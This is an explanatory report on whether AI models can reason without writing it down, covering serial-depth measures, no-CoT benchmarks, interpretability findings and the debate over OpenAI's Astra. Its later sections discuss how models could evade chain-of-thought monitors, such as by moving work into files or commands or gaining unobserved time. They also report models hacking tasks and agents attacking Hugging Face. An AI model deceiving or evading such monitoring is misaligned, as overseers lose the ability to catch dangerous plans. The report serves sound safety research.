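The test is deliberately lenient and counts a model's chain-of-thought tokens as readable even if reinforcement learning turns them into gibberish. Redwood Research accepted this because it wanted a figure that developers can work out before training a model, from the architecture and training plan alone. A low NLS depth therefore limits how much serial work a model can do between tokens, but doesn't show that anyone can follow what it writes.

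For a standard transformer, NLS depth is roughly

layers · (4 · ⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17),

where context is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 262,144 tokens has a depth of about 80 · (52 + 18 + 17) = 6,960. Doubling the context adds 80 to this and doubling the width adds 320, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

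### Why the same model scores 4,490 and 1,954

Redwood Research puts the depth of Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's figure, because Redwood allows more powerful gates. Each gate can compute any function that takes two 32-bit numbers and returns a 32-bit number. The circuit can have at most 10^26 gates.

One of these gates can combine several operations. Multiplying two inputs by fixed weights, adding the products and setting a negative result to zero takes three steps under the original rules but only one here, because the whole calculation is a single function of two numbers. Gemma's values have only 16 bits, so a wire can carry two of them, which saves a round in many of the sums.

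The circuit can also do more work in parallel. To normalise a vector and multiply it by a matrix, it can compute the scaling factor during the multiplication and apply it at the end. The original rules also allow this, but the hand calculation didn't use it. This change saves the most depth. The four normalisation steps in a layer now add at most about ten to the layer's depth, instead of 68.

| Part of Gemma 3 1B | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Redwood Research |
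|---|---|---|
| Layer with a 512-token window | 169 | 73 |
| Layer that attends to the whole text | 181 | 79 |
| Input and output | 48 | 32 |
| Whole model | 4,490 | 1,954 |

The short formula gives 1,976 for this model, very close to the detailed count.

A depth figure means little on its own, and only figures from the same method are comparable. Even then, someone who works harder at finding shortcuts will report a lower number. Redwood Research recommends that developers with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's and put the same effort into both calculations.

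### How fast depth is growing

Among models with public weights, NLS depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters (the fitted exponent is 0.26), so a model with twice the depth tends to have about 16 times as many active parameters.

Redwood Research uses this to forecast how depth will grow. A common rule for efficient training is to increase data in proportion to the number of active parameters. Training compute then grows as the square of the parameter count, and depth grows as the eighth root of training compute. The compute behind leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so depth should grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year. At that rate, depth doubles every three to four years.

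This is a projection, and recent open models have grown more slowly. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

Changes in architecture can have a much larger effect on serial depth. Running all of a model's layers twice doubles its depth, which equals about three and a half years of projected growth. A latent chain of thought with 1,000 steps multiplies the depth by 1,000, which is about ten doublings, or about 35 years of projected growth.

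### Where the measure goes wrong

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has a far higher NLS depth than similar models because of a computation that has no learned parameters and couldn't plausibly carry out any reasoning. Twice in each of its 61 layers, the model repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers until they meet a certain condition. Each of these procedures has a depth of 100, so together they contribute 12,200. Leaving them out shortens the longest path by only 25%, because other long paths run in parallel with them.

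Redwood Research considers this a flaw in its definition. Gates that take two 256-bit inputs could do each rescaling procedure in one step, but they could also compute whole learned parts of a network in one step unless the definition changed in other ways. A better measure might weight each path by how much computation happens along it.

Kimi-K3 is harder to judge. Its high serial depth comes from a form of delta-rule memory, which uses learned parameters. Redwood Research finds this somewhat concerning, but probably less concerning than reaching the same depth by stacking more layers.

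The choice of which points count as readable can matter much more than either of these. Some experimental models feed back a weighted mixture of several likely tokens instead of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these mixtures as readable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training is unchanged. Redwood Research counts them as opaque because the model never saw such mixtures in its initial training. For a chain of 1,000 steps, the two resulting depths differ by a factor of about 1,000.

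Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest ways to test whether a point is readable. One is to check whether people, or a second model in their place, can answer questions about the system's reasoning from that point alone. Another is to paraphrase the text there and see whether performance drops. A drop would suggest that the model relied on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words. Both tests require a trained model, so they can't help a developer decide which architecture to train.

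Depth also measures what an architecture permits, whether or not the trained model uses it. The full-bandwidth transformer, for example, seems to have made little use of its long hidden chain.

Serial depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. Many agents exchanging hidden vectors could do far more unreadable computation than one such agent in the same time, with little or no increase in depth. Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total computation between readable points.

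### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model Astra with recurrent depth. Its source was an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026) reported in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in hidden vectors.)

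Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, reports that other researchers were also alarmed. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out why OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies, which might copy the technique and take it further.

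OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours in a post saying that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him to the post.

Some of the alarm came from confusion about what looping does. Kahn wrote that a looped transformer's only natural-language output is its final answer. This is wrong, because the model still writes a token after every forward pass and can still reason in text. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka made this point with Nanbeige 4.2, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice. He considers this a minor tweak, much like adding layers. Nanbeige's developers found that running the layers more than twice brought hardly any gain and made training much slower.

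### What a factor of two does and doesn't settle

If Pachocki's statement covers whole answers, it rules out the most worrying designs, in which a hidden state carried from token to token through a long answer would multiply the serial depth by hundreds or thousands. A model whose serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's still has to write out most long serial work.

The statement gives no absolute number, since OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. Pachocki also didn't explain how he measured depth, or whether he meant the computation for one token or for a whole answer. The distinction matters if Astra's loops share a cache, because the hidden chain of computation can then grow with the length of the text.

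GPT-4 is also an old point of comparison, released three and a half years before Astra. At the projected growth rate, a factor of 1.22 a year, depth would have doubled in that time without any loops. But OpenAI's more recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, and Redwood Research thinks it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as the models just before it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) guesses that Astra runs three or four loops over a stack somewhat shallower than GPT-4's.

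Greenblatt objected that the figure applies only to Astra's current depth setting, which may be adjustable, like the loop count in Huginn. He asked whether OpenAI could make Astra much deeper, and more capable, with little or no extra training, and whether the new design makes it natural to add far more depth in future models. An ordinary transformer's depth can't be adjusted this way, because adding layers means training a larger model.

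Published models suggest that looping may not scale easily. Huginn averaged 32 loops, but later looped models have run fewer. Ouro runs four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, runs two. However, all of these models are small by current standards, and their developers may have had less reason than OpenAI to learn how to train with many loops.

Experts also disagree about how much depth would be dangerous. Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, proposed that a model still reasons mainly in text if no more than 100,000 serial operations happen without passing through words. He counted about 400 operations in one pass of GPT-3, so on this standard a model could loop 250 times. (Redwood's formula gives about 8,000 for GPT-3, which shows how much such thresholds depend on the way of counting.)

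Geoffrey Irving considers limits like this far too loose. Circuit complexity experts told him that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low, and he called a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound". The theory supports his view for problems whose steps can be combined in pairs, such as shuffles. For problems without such shortcuts, doubling the depth allows only about twice as many steps, so a factor of two matters much less.

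### Calls for disclosure

Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture later. In *An Alien Mind*, five days after the report, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable, but gave no depth figure or description of the architecture. OpenAI had reported that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed this to greater intelligence rather than architecture changes. Outsiders can't check that explanation without knowing how Astra's depth compares with that of its immediate predecessors.

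Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had made some progress towards such a standard in an issue brief. The brief advises developers to prefer, all else being equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight.

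The most detailed plan is Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 10, 2026), under which companies would publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The plan includes internal prototypes because a company can abandon a design more easily before building a product around it. Companies would also publish their method and apply it to open-weight models, so that a statement such as "twice as deep as Gemma 3 27B" would have a definite meaning, unlike a comparison with GPT-4.

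Third parties would verify the figures, but they wouldn't necessarily need to see the architecture. Redwood Research suggests that interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements to the verifier could be enough. It also wants companies to say in advance which architectures they think threaten monitoring, and what evidence would persuade them that such a design is safe to use.

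## What current models compute without written reasoning

Serial depth shows only what an architecture permits, so researchers also test what trained models can do when they must answer without writing anything first. They usually report the results as a no-CoT time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success without a chain of thought.

### A horizon of about three minutes

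*Think Fast* (Gould et al., June 2026) measures this horizon on more than 30 benchmarks. Most require a single-token answer, which leaves no room for written steps. The subjects include arithmetic, competition maths, science exams, logic puzzles, chess, programming and spotting sabotage by AI agents. Six benchmarks require a longer answer, such as a program, but still allow no reasoning before it.

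Every question has an estimated human completion time. Gould and colleagues correct the scores for lucky guesses, give each benchmark equal weight and fit a logistic curve, which has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s).

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. They then refit the curve to thousands of random resamples of the data, allowing for errors in the human times, to see how much h varies.

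OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Across models released from 2019 to April 2026, the horizon doubled about once a year. Gould and colleagues forecast that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

An earlier measurement used only easy competition problems. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and found that time horizons doubled every nine months. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical AIME participant would take on each problem, rather than timing people, and thought the estimates looked roughly reasonable.

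### Astra runs off the scale

In September 2026, members of the *Think Fast* team ran their public benchmarks on GPT-6 Astra and reported the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

The curve fits such scores badly. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, it gives a horizon of 2.5 hours with a steepness s of only 0.276, so the predicted success rate falls from 50% at the horizon to 35% for tasks ten times longer. By the same formula, Astra would solve about a third of tasks that take people 32 hours, which is implausible. The curve is flat because Astra gets nearly everything right on some benchmarks with fairly long tasks and fails at some very short puzzles. The 95% interval for the horizon runs from 13 minutes to longer than any task in the suite.

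To steepen the curve, the team added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with human times from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. They chose ten to balance the ten benchmarks on which Astra had scored close to the maximum.

| Benchmarks in the fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 31 with short answers | 2.5 hours | 60 seconds |
| the same, plus ten invented ones at zero | 18.7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
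| all 37 | 4.1 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| the same, plus ten invented ones at zero | 25.4 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

With the zeros added, the interval for short answers runs from 8 minutes to 1 hour. The team adopted this as its range for Astra and thinks the true value is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Dropping every benchmark on which Astra's score hardly varied between questions gave an estimate of 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it leaves out the tasks Astra is best at.

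The 80% horizon hardly changes between versions of the fit. In all of them, Astra is reliable without a chain of thought only on tasks that take people a minute or two.

### The objection to the added zeros

One reader of the post objected that the zeros are an assumption about what the team wanted to measure. The real data give no reason to expect a score of exactly zero on two-hour tasks, and the reader wouldn't have been surprised by 60% on tasks of two to four hours. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success doesn't fall with task length as the curve requires. If it had one, it would be above 8 minutes.

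The team replied that we can learn little from a fit dominated by near-perfect scores either. Astra does badly on some short puzzles, so the suite could easily have included longer ones that it would fail. They added that the estimate falls a long way under much weaker assumptions. Adding three invented benchmarks starting at 32 hours lowers the median of the resampled fits from 7.2 hours to 1 hour, and adding a single one at 32 hours lowers it to 1.6 hours. Across all the variations they tried, the median stayed between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours.

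This reply deals well with the very long tasks, but the objection was mainly about tasks of a few hours, where the team's zeros begin. The lower limit of 8 minutes is therefore much better supported than the upper limit of an hour. Both sides agree that only real benchmarks with tasks of several hours could settle the upper limit.

A separate measurement supports a large jump. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition maths alone and found a horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. On the competition maths in the *Think Fast* suite, Astra's horizon is 15 minutes using the direct fit and 24 minutes using the median of the resampled fits.

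If the true figure is near 30 minutes, then in September 2026 Astra reached the level that the June forecast gave for the end of the decade.

### What Astra can and can't do at once

A single number hides how uneven the results are. The table gives raw accuracy without a chain of thought on some of the benchmarks.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following up to ten references in a row | 63% | 100% |
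| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Working out who believes what (Sally-Anne) | 59% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 3% | 35% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Hashing | 4% | 20% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

In the two ARC-AGI benchmarks, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Tower of London is a planning puzzle that involves moving balls between pegs, and KenKen is like sudoku with arithmetic.

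Astra's scores only partly fit the idea that it fails where a task needs many serial steps. Sudoku and KenKen fit, since they often require one deduction after another, or a guess that the solver later has to take back. The other rows fit less well: Astra gets only 24% on crosswords, which depend more on vocabulary and wordplay than on long chains of deduction, but 70% on Tower of London, which is all about sequences of moves. Its perfect score on following ten references in a row doesn't show that it can take ten serial steps, because a model could do the task in four by pointer doubling, which can follow ten references within a text using about five layers.

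Hashing is a better candidate because a long hash computation has no known parallel shortcut. Astra's score on hashing rose from 4% to 20%, but Astra still fails most of the time.

### Accuracy against the number of steps

Comparing problems of the same kind with different numbers of steps is a fairer test than comparing sudoku with chess. Kurtulush (2026) did this in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, testing three open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The models answered first with almost no room to write and then with a chain of thought. Kurtulush estimated the number of steps by counting calculations in GSM8K and equations in MATH. The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B.

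| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with chain | MATH, direct | MATH, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

Accuracy falls steeply as the number of steps grows when models answer without a chain of thought, but hardly falls when they write one. On two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, a chain of thought added at most 4.6 points for any of the three models.

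In the GSM8K column, accuracy stays at 54% up to three steps and then drops to 18%. A fixed risk of error at each step should produce a steady decline, so this looks more like a limit on how many steps the model can do without writing them out. The evidence is thin for the shortest and longest problems, though. Only 48 problems had one step and only 14 had seven or more, so the 7.1% accuracy on the longest problems is a single correct answer.

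The number of layers alone doesn't explain the limit. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers, about nine for each step of a seven-step problem, and a designer could fit a lot of arithmetic into nine layers. Training may never have produced a procedure that uses them well. Problems with more steps also tend to be longer and harder in other ways, and a chain of thought gives the model more total computation as well as more depth. Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of computation and depth.

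The paper labels GSM8K and MATH "P-complete", which is misleading because complexity classes don't apply to a fixed set of problems with a few steps each.

Memorization doesn't seem to explain the pattern. When Kurtulush used versions of the GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy without written reasoning fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, but a chain of thought still added about 60 percentage points.

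### Chains of remembered facts

Another kind of test uses multi-hop questions, in which the model has to recall each fact before it can look up the next. Pointer doubling can't shorten these steps as easily as it can shorten chains of references within a text, because the model would need to have stored the combined facts or to look up an enormous number of possible facts in parallel.

In an informal test after Astra's release, one researcher put 24 newly written questions to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, told both to answer with the first token, and repeated each question at least 20 times. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

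One group of questions shared the same final steps. In the shortest, the model had to start from Belgrade, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The others described Belgrade instead of naming it, so the model had to identify the city first.

| Starting point | Lookups needed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
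|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital city down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described through Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The researcher concluded that when some of the facts are fairly obscure, Astra can manage about four or five hops and Sol two or three. The kind of fact also matters, not just the number of hops. Astra was right every time on a question about a physicist whose first name begins like the grain used for sake, even when the question described the Japanese flag instead of naming the drink.

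Astra can't have memorised the answers because the questions were new, but it may still have skipped some of the hops. A model whose training data often mentions Einstein and the Danube together might get from one to the other without going through Ulm. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), it is unclear whether models generally break such questions into single steps or store the combined relation. To find out, researchers have to look for the intermediate answers inside the network.

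### Intermediate steps inside a pass

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method approximates part of the network with a more readable one made of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable idea, and then traces how the features affect one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

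Replacing the Texas features in the original model with California ones, found using a question about Oakland, changed the model's answer to "Sacramento". So the model did use the state as an intermediate result, in two serial steps within one pass. The same analysis also found a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin, in parallel with the two-step route.

The same study also found that the model can plan a word well before writing it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model had picked out candidates for the last word before writing the six words that precede it.

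The candidates also influenced those six words. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which prepares for a comparison with an animal, and suppressing them made the model lead up to "habit" instead. Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Changing the same features at other positions in the rabbit poem had no effect.

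"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found planned words in only about half the poems it examined. Either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes, or the paper's method misses some of the features that represent planned words. The paper estimates that the method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts it was tried on.

*What's the Plan?* (2026) looks for the same behaviour with simpler methods. It distinguishes forward planning, in which a representation of the rhyme appears at the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which the words of the second line lead up to that rhyme. In many models, adding a suitable vector at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words before it. The paper also reports that the method works on answers to questions, where a model prepares for a word such as "whale" before reaching it.

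The six-word distance in the text is a poor measure of serial depth. Going from a sound to a word that rhymes with it takes perhaps two steps, and the network can consider all the candidates in parallel. Later passes then use attention to retrieve the choice from the line break. These experiments don't show that the model works out where each candidate would lead and compares the results.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

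Chess comes closer to that kind of planning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine also searches through possible continuations, but the researchers switched off this search, so the network chose each move in one forward pass. Without search, it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens, and every square can attend to every other.

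They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't, because looking ahead is most likely to matter in these positions. They count each player's turn as a separate move. In a typical puzzle, White sacrifices a piece on the first move, Black takes it on the second, and White wins with the third.

To locate the relevant information, Jenner and colleagues changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on both versions, and copied the vector at one square from the altered run into the original run. After layer 10, copying the vector at the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's target square, the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

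An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the target square of the third move back to the target square of the first. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for a position, and setting only this head's weight between these two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move and seem to compute, for example, what a knight could do from the square it will reach.

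Finally, a simple classifier trained on the network's vectors could predict the best third move, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. The network thus represents a move two turns ahead.

A follow-up by Cruz (2025), *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and processes more than one line of play. The depth of this look-ahead depends strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the original analysis on puzzles where the network ends up giving the right move little probability, and argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead.

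These results show that training can produce look-ahead within a single pass of only 15 layers, but we can't infer from them how often language models do anything similar. The chess network was trained only on chess, its board always has 64 squares, and Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions where it succeeds. Astra's 78% on chess puzzles suggests that it may also look ahead, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its internal vectors to check.

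### Why human minutes don't count serial steps

The time a person needs for a task depends on reading, remembering and calculating one thing at a time, much of which a transformer does in parallel. One of Astra's longest time horizons in the *Think Fast* suite, 1.5 hours, is for spotting sabotage in records of an AI agent's actions. People must read such a record from top to bottom, while the model processes it all at once.

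Astra also does poorly on some tasks that people can finish quickly. Someone who knows the facts could probably answer the six-step question about Einstein's birthplace in under two minutes, but Astra gets it right only a fifth of the time. On KenKen, its horizon is about 32 seconds. A horizon of 20 or 30 minutes therefore doesn't mean that Astra can do that much arbitrary human thought in one pass. Across the 16 benchmarks with usable fits of their own, the horizons range from 23 seconds to 1.5 hours, with a median of about four minutes.

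Recall can lengthen a model's horizon even if its reasoning hasn't improved. A model that has seen a competition problem, or a very similar one, may remember the answer or a trick that would save a person most of the work. This particularly affects maths horizons, because many old competition problems and their solutions are online. Newly written questions avoid this, but the multi-hop test had only 24 of them, and they weren't selected systematically.

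Scores also depend on how the models are prompted and sampled. *Think Fast* gave Astra a new instruction to answer from immediate recall, without planning or checking, and sampled each answer once, whereas it sampled earlier models eight times with a different instruction. The paper says these differences probably don't matter much, but the comparison with GPT-5.5 isn't exact. Astra also does better on competition maths when it gets filler tokens, and training a model specifically to answer without a chain might raise its scores further. These results are therefore better read as what the models managed under one set of conditions than as their limits.

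Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's interface to know what Astra does before it answers, and the interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens. If that count is right, Astra wrote no concealed chain of thought, but it could still have run extra loops or carried hidden state.

Greater depth alone may not explain Astra's results. On the institute's maths test, Astra's horizon was nearly nine times GPT-5.6 Sol's, while outside estimates suggest it is perhaps two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. One proposed explanation is that looping helps with recall. An ordinary transformer may compute an intermediate answer only in its late layers, after the layers that store the next fact. A looped network passes through those layers again, so it can use the intermediate answer to retrieve that fact.

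If so, a modest increase in depth could allow several more hops. But better training, more memorised facts or a wider network could produce the same scores, and nobody can tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

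## Whether the depth limit constrains hidden planning

In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations used the depth limit to argue that developers should read what their models write while reasoning. They included Ryan Greenblatt, Geoffrey Irving, Jakub Pachocki and Fabien Roger, who a year later disagreed about Astra. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, reason from four premises:

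1. One forward pass can do only a limited amount of serial work.
2. The most dangerous plans take more serial work than that.
3. The model therefore has to pass some of this work through text that it writes.
4. People, or other AI systems, can understand the text.

If all four are true, someone who reads the text can catch a dangerous plan before the model carries it out. Korbak and colleagues caution that the text will contain some of the reasoning but could leave out the incriminating part and look harmless.

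Korbak and colleagues also distinguish reasoning that a model must write out to do a task from reasoning it writes out by habit, which models often do on tasks they could complete without it. Monitors benefit from both. Models about to cheat on a task have written "Let's hack" in their chains of thought, but Korbak and colleagues don't know how many such catches came from necessity and how many from habit. The depth limit gives a reason to expect written reasoning only when the task requires it. Training can remove a habit, and no theorem prevents that. An admission of cheating in a chain of thought is therefore evidence for the depth argument only if the model couldn't have done the task in one pass.

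### How much a shallow pass can hold

Depth does limit how much serial computation an ordinary transformer can do in a single pass, but the limit is loose. With suitable weights, 80 layers could do far more serial work than any trained model seems to do, so better training can increase hidden reasoning without adding layers.

Adding layers also seems to help a great deal. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports an estimate from open-weight models that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the no-CoT time horizon, though the team that made the estimate isn't very confident in it. Adding layers may help less with avoiding detection. The same post cites a rough calculation by Joey Yudelson that a model needs six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on a sabotage benchmark. Both figures are for added layers, and extra loops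 through the same layers may well help less.

### Planning with and without chance

Complexity theory gives some support to the claim that dangerous plans need long serial computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 theorem about planning and infer that it would be hard to do much planning in one pass through a network of limited depth.

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. The input lists a set of states, the actions available in each, the reward for each action, and the probability that it leads to each other state. The planner wants the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected total reward. The usual method works backwards from the end:

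V(s, t) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, t + 1) ]

Here V(s, t) is the best expected reward still available from state s at time t, r is the immediate reward, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Each round needs the values from the round before, so a plan of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 rounds.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is complete for P, so it almost certainly has no highly parallel algorithm. Circuit evaluation translates into it quite directly. Let every gate be a state. At an OR gate, the planner chooses which of the two input wires to follow back, and at an AND gate a coin flip chooses. The planner earns a reward of 1 on arriving at an input bit that is 1. An OR gate is then worth the larger of its two inputs and an AND gate is worth their average, so the output gate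 is worth exactly 1 if the circuit outputs 1, and less than 1 otherwise. (We can get rid of NOT gates beforehand by moving them down to the input bits.)

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that the problem becomes easy to parallelise when each action has only one possible outcome. The best 1,024-step path between two states is then the best combination of two 512-step paths that meet at a midpoint. As in pointer doubling, but with a choice of midpoint, a table of the best paths between all pairs of states can double the path length it covers in each round, so ten rounds cover 1,024 steps.

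When outcomes depend on chance, two halves of a plan no longer combine so neatly. The best early action depends on the value of each possible later state, and no short table records the best first half for every possible second half. Planning a route is the easy kind of problem on a fixed map, but it becomes the hard kind if roads close at random along the way.

The theorem supports the safety argument less than it first appears to, because it concerns *exact* optima and the circuit translation depends heavily on exactness. With 20 levels of AND gates, the difference in reward between a circuit that outputs 1 and one that outputs 0 can be as small as one part in a million, which is too small to matter to anyone planning a real crime.

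Approximate planning can require much less depth. Suppose each step's reward counts for 90% of the one before. After 44 rounds of the formula above, the error is at most 1% of the largest possible total reward, regardless of the number of states. Each round consists of products, sums and comparisons, which constant-depth threshold circuits can do, so this version of the problem lies in TC0. *Solving H-horizon, stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log(H)* shows that even without such discounting, the time needed to find a nearly optimal plan can grow only logarithmically with the number of steps.

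Real planning is also harder than the problem in the theorem because the planner isn't given a list of every possible situation. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) found that the difficulty ranges from highly parallelisable classes to exponential memory, depending on how the input describes the problem and what kind of policy the planner may use. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning is complete for polynomial memory when the planner can't fully observe the current state. A model trying to deceive its developers is in this position because it can't observe what they have noticed.

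But a written chain of thought doesn't solve these harder problems either. With a chain of polynomial length, a transformer can solve only problems in P, so in the worst cases it has to settle for rules of thumb whether it writes or not. The safety argument depends on how much worse its rules of thumb are when it applies them without writing, and we can't determine that from complexity theory.

### Harm without deep search

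A model can also do harm without solving a hard planning problem. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many probably do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights out of the company. They expect exceptions to become more common as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. For example, a system with permission to approve payments can do damage with one wrong approval.

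A model may also recall a plan instead of working it out. Its training data contains an enormous number of strategies that people have tried and written about, and recalling one takes far fewer serial steps than inventing it did.

Reinforcement learning can build a strategy into a model's weights without anyone writing it down. Over millions of attempts, training strengthens whatever leads to reward, including early moves whose reward comes only much later. The trained model can then make those moves without comparing their consequences, because training has in effect already done so. Since the model isn't choosing by consequences when it acts, this isn't hidden planning in the strict sense, but the result can be just as harmful. The strategy will be most reliable in situations like those in training, which is somewhat reassuring if the worst cases are new to the model.

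Long plans can also consist of many short decisions. Someone who walks through a simple maze with one hand on the wall will reach the exit after thousands of steps without thinking more than one step ahead, because their position records their progress. An AI agent's surroundings can also record its progress. The agent edits a file, runs a program or leaves a note, and in a later pass it only needs to look at the current state and take the next step.

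The architectural limit still applies to agents. Redwood Research counts textual notes, summaries and messages between agents as readable points, so they don't increase hidden serial depth, however long an agent works. But the work may pass through commands, code and files instead of the chain of thought. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought can miss it, and each action may look ordinary on its own.

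*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* concludes from the attack on Hugging Face that subverting oversight takes less hidden reasoning than it had seemed. A model wouldn't need to work out a complete plan in one pass if a short first step could gain it some unobserved time to think. A reader objected in the comments that the incident is no evidence of models getting past monitors, because OpenAI wasn't monitoring those agents. The author agreed about the incident but still thought that this kind of scheming requires less thought than expected.

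Developers can make misbehaviour require more reasoning. The evaluation organisation METR gives the example of lying, which a model may manage in a single pass. If investigators question two copies of the model separately, both copies have to settle on the same lie, which takes more thought. METR considers it much easier to make bad behaviour difficult enough to benefit from a chain of thought than to make it impossible.

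### What remains when the chain is gone

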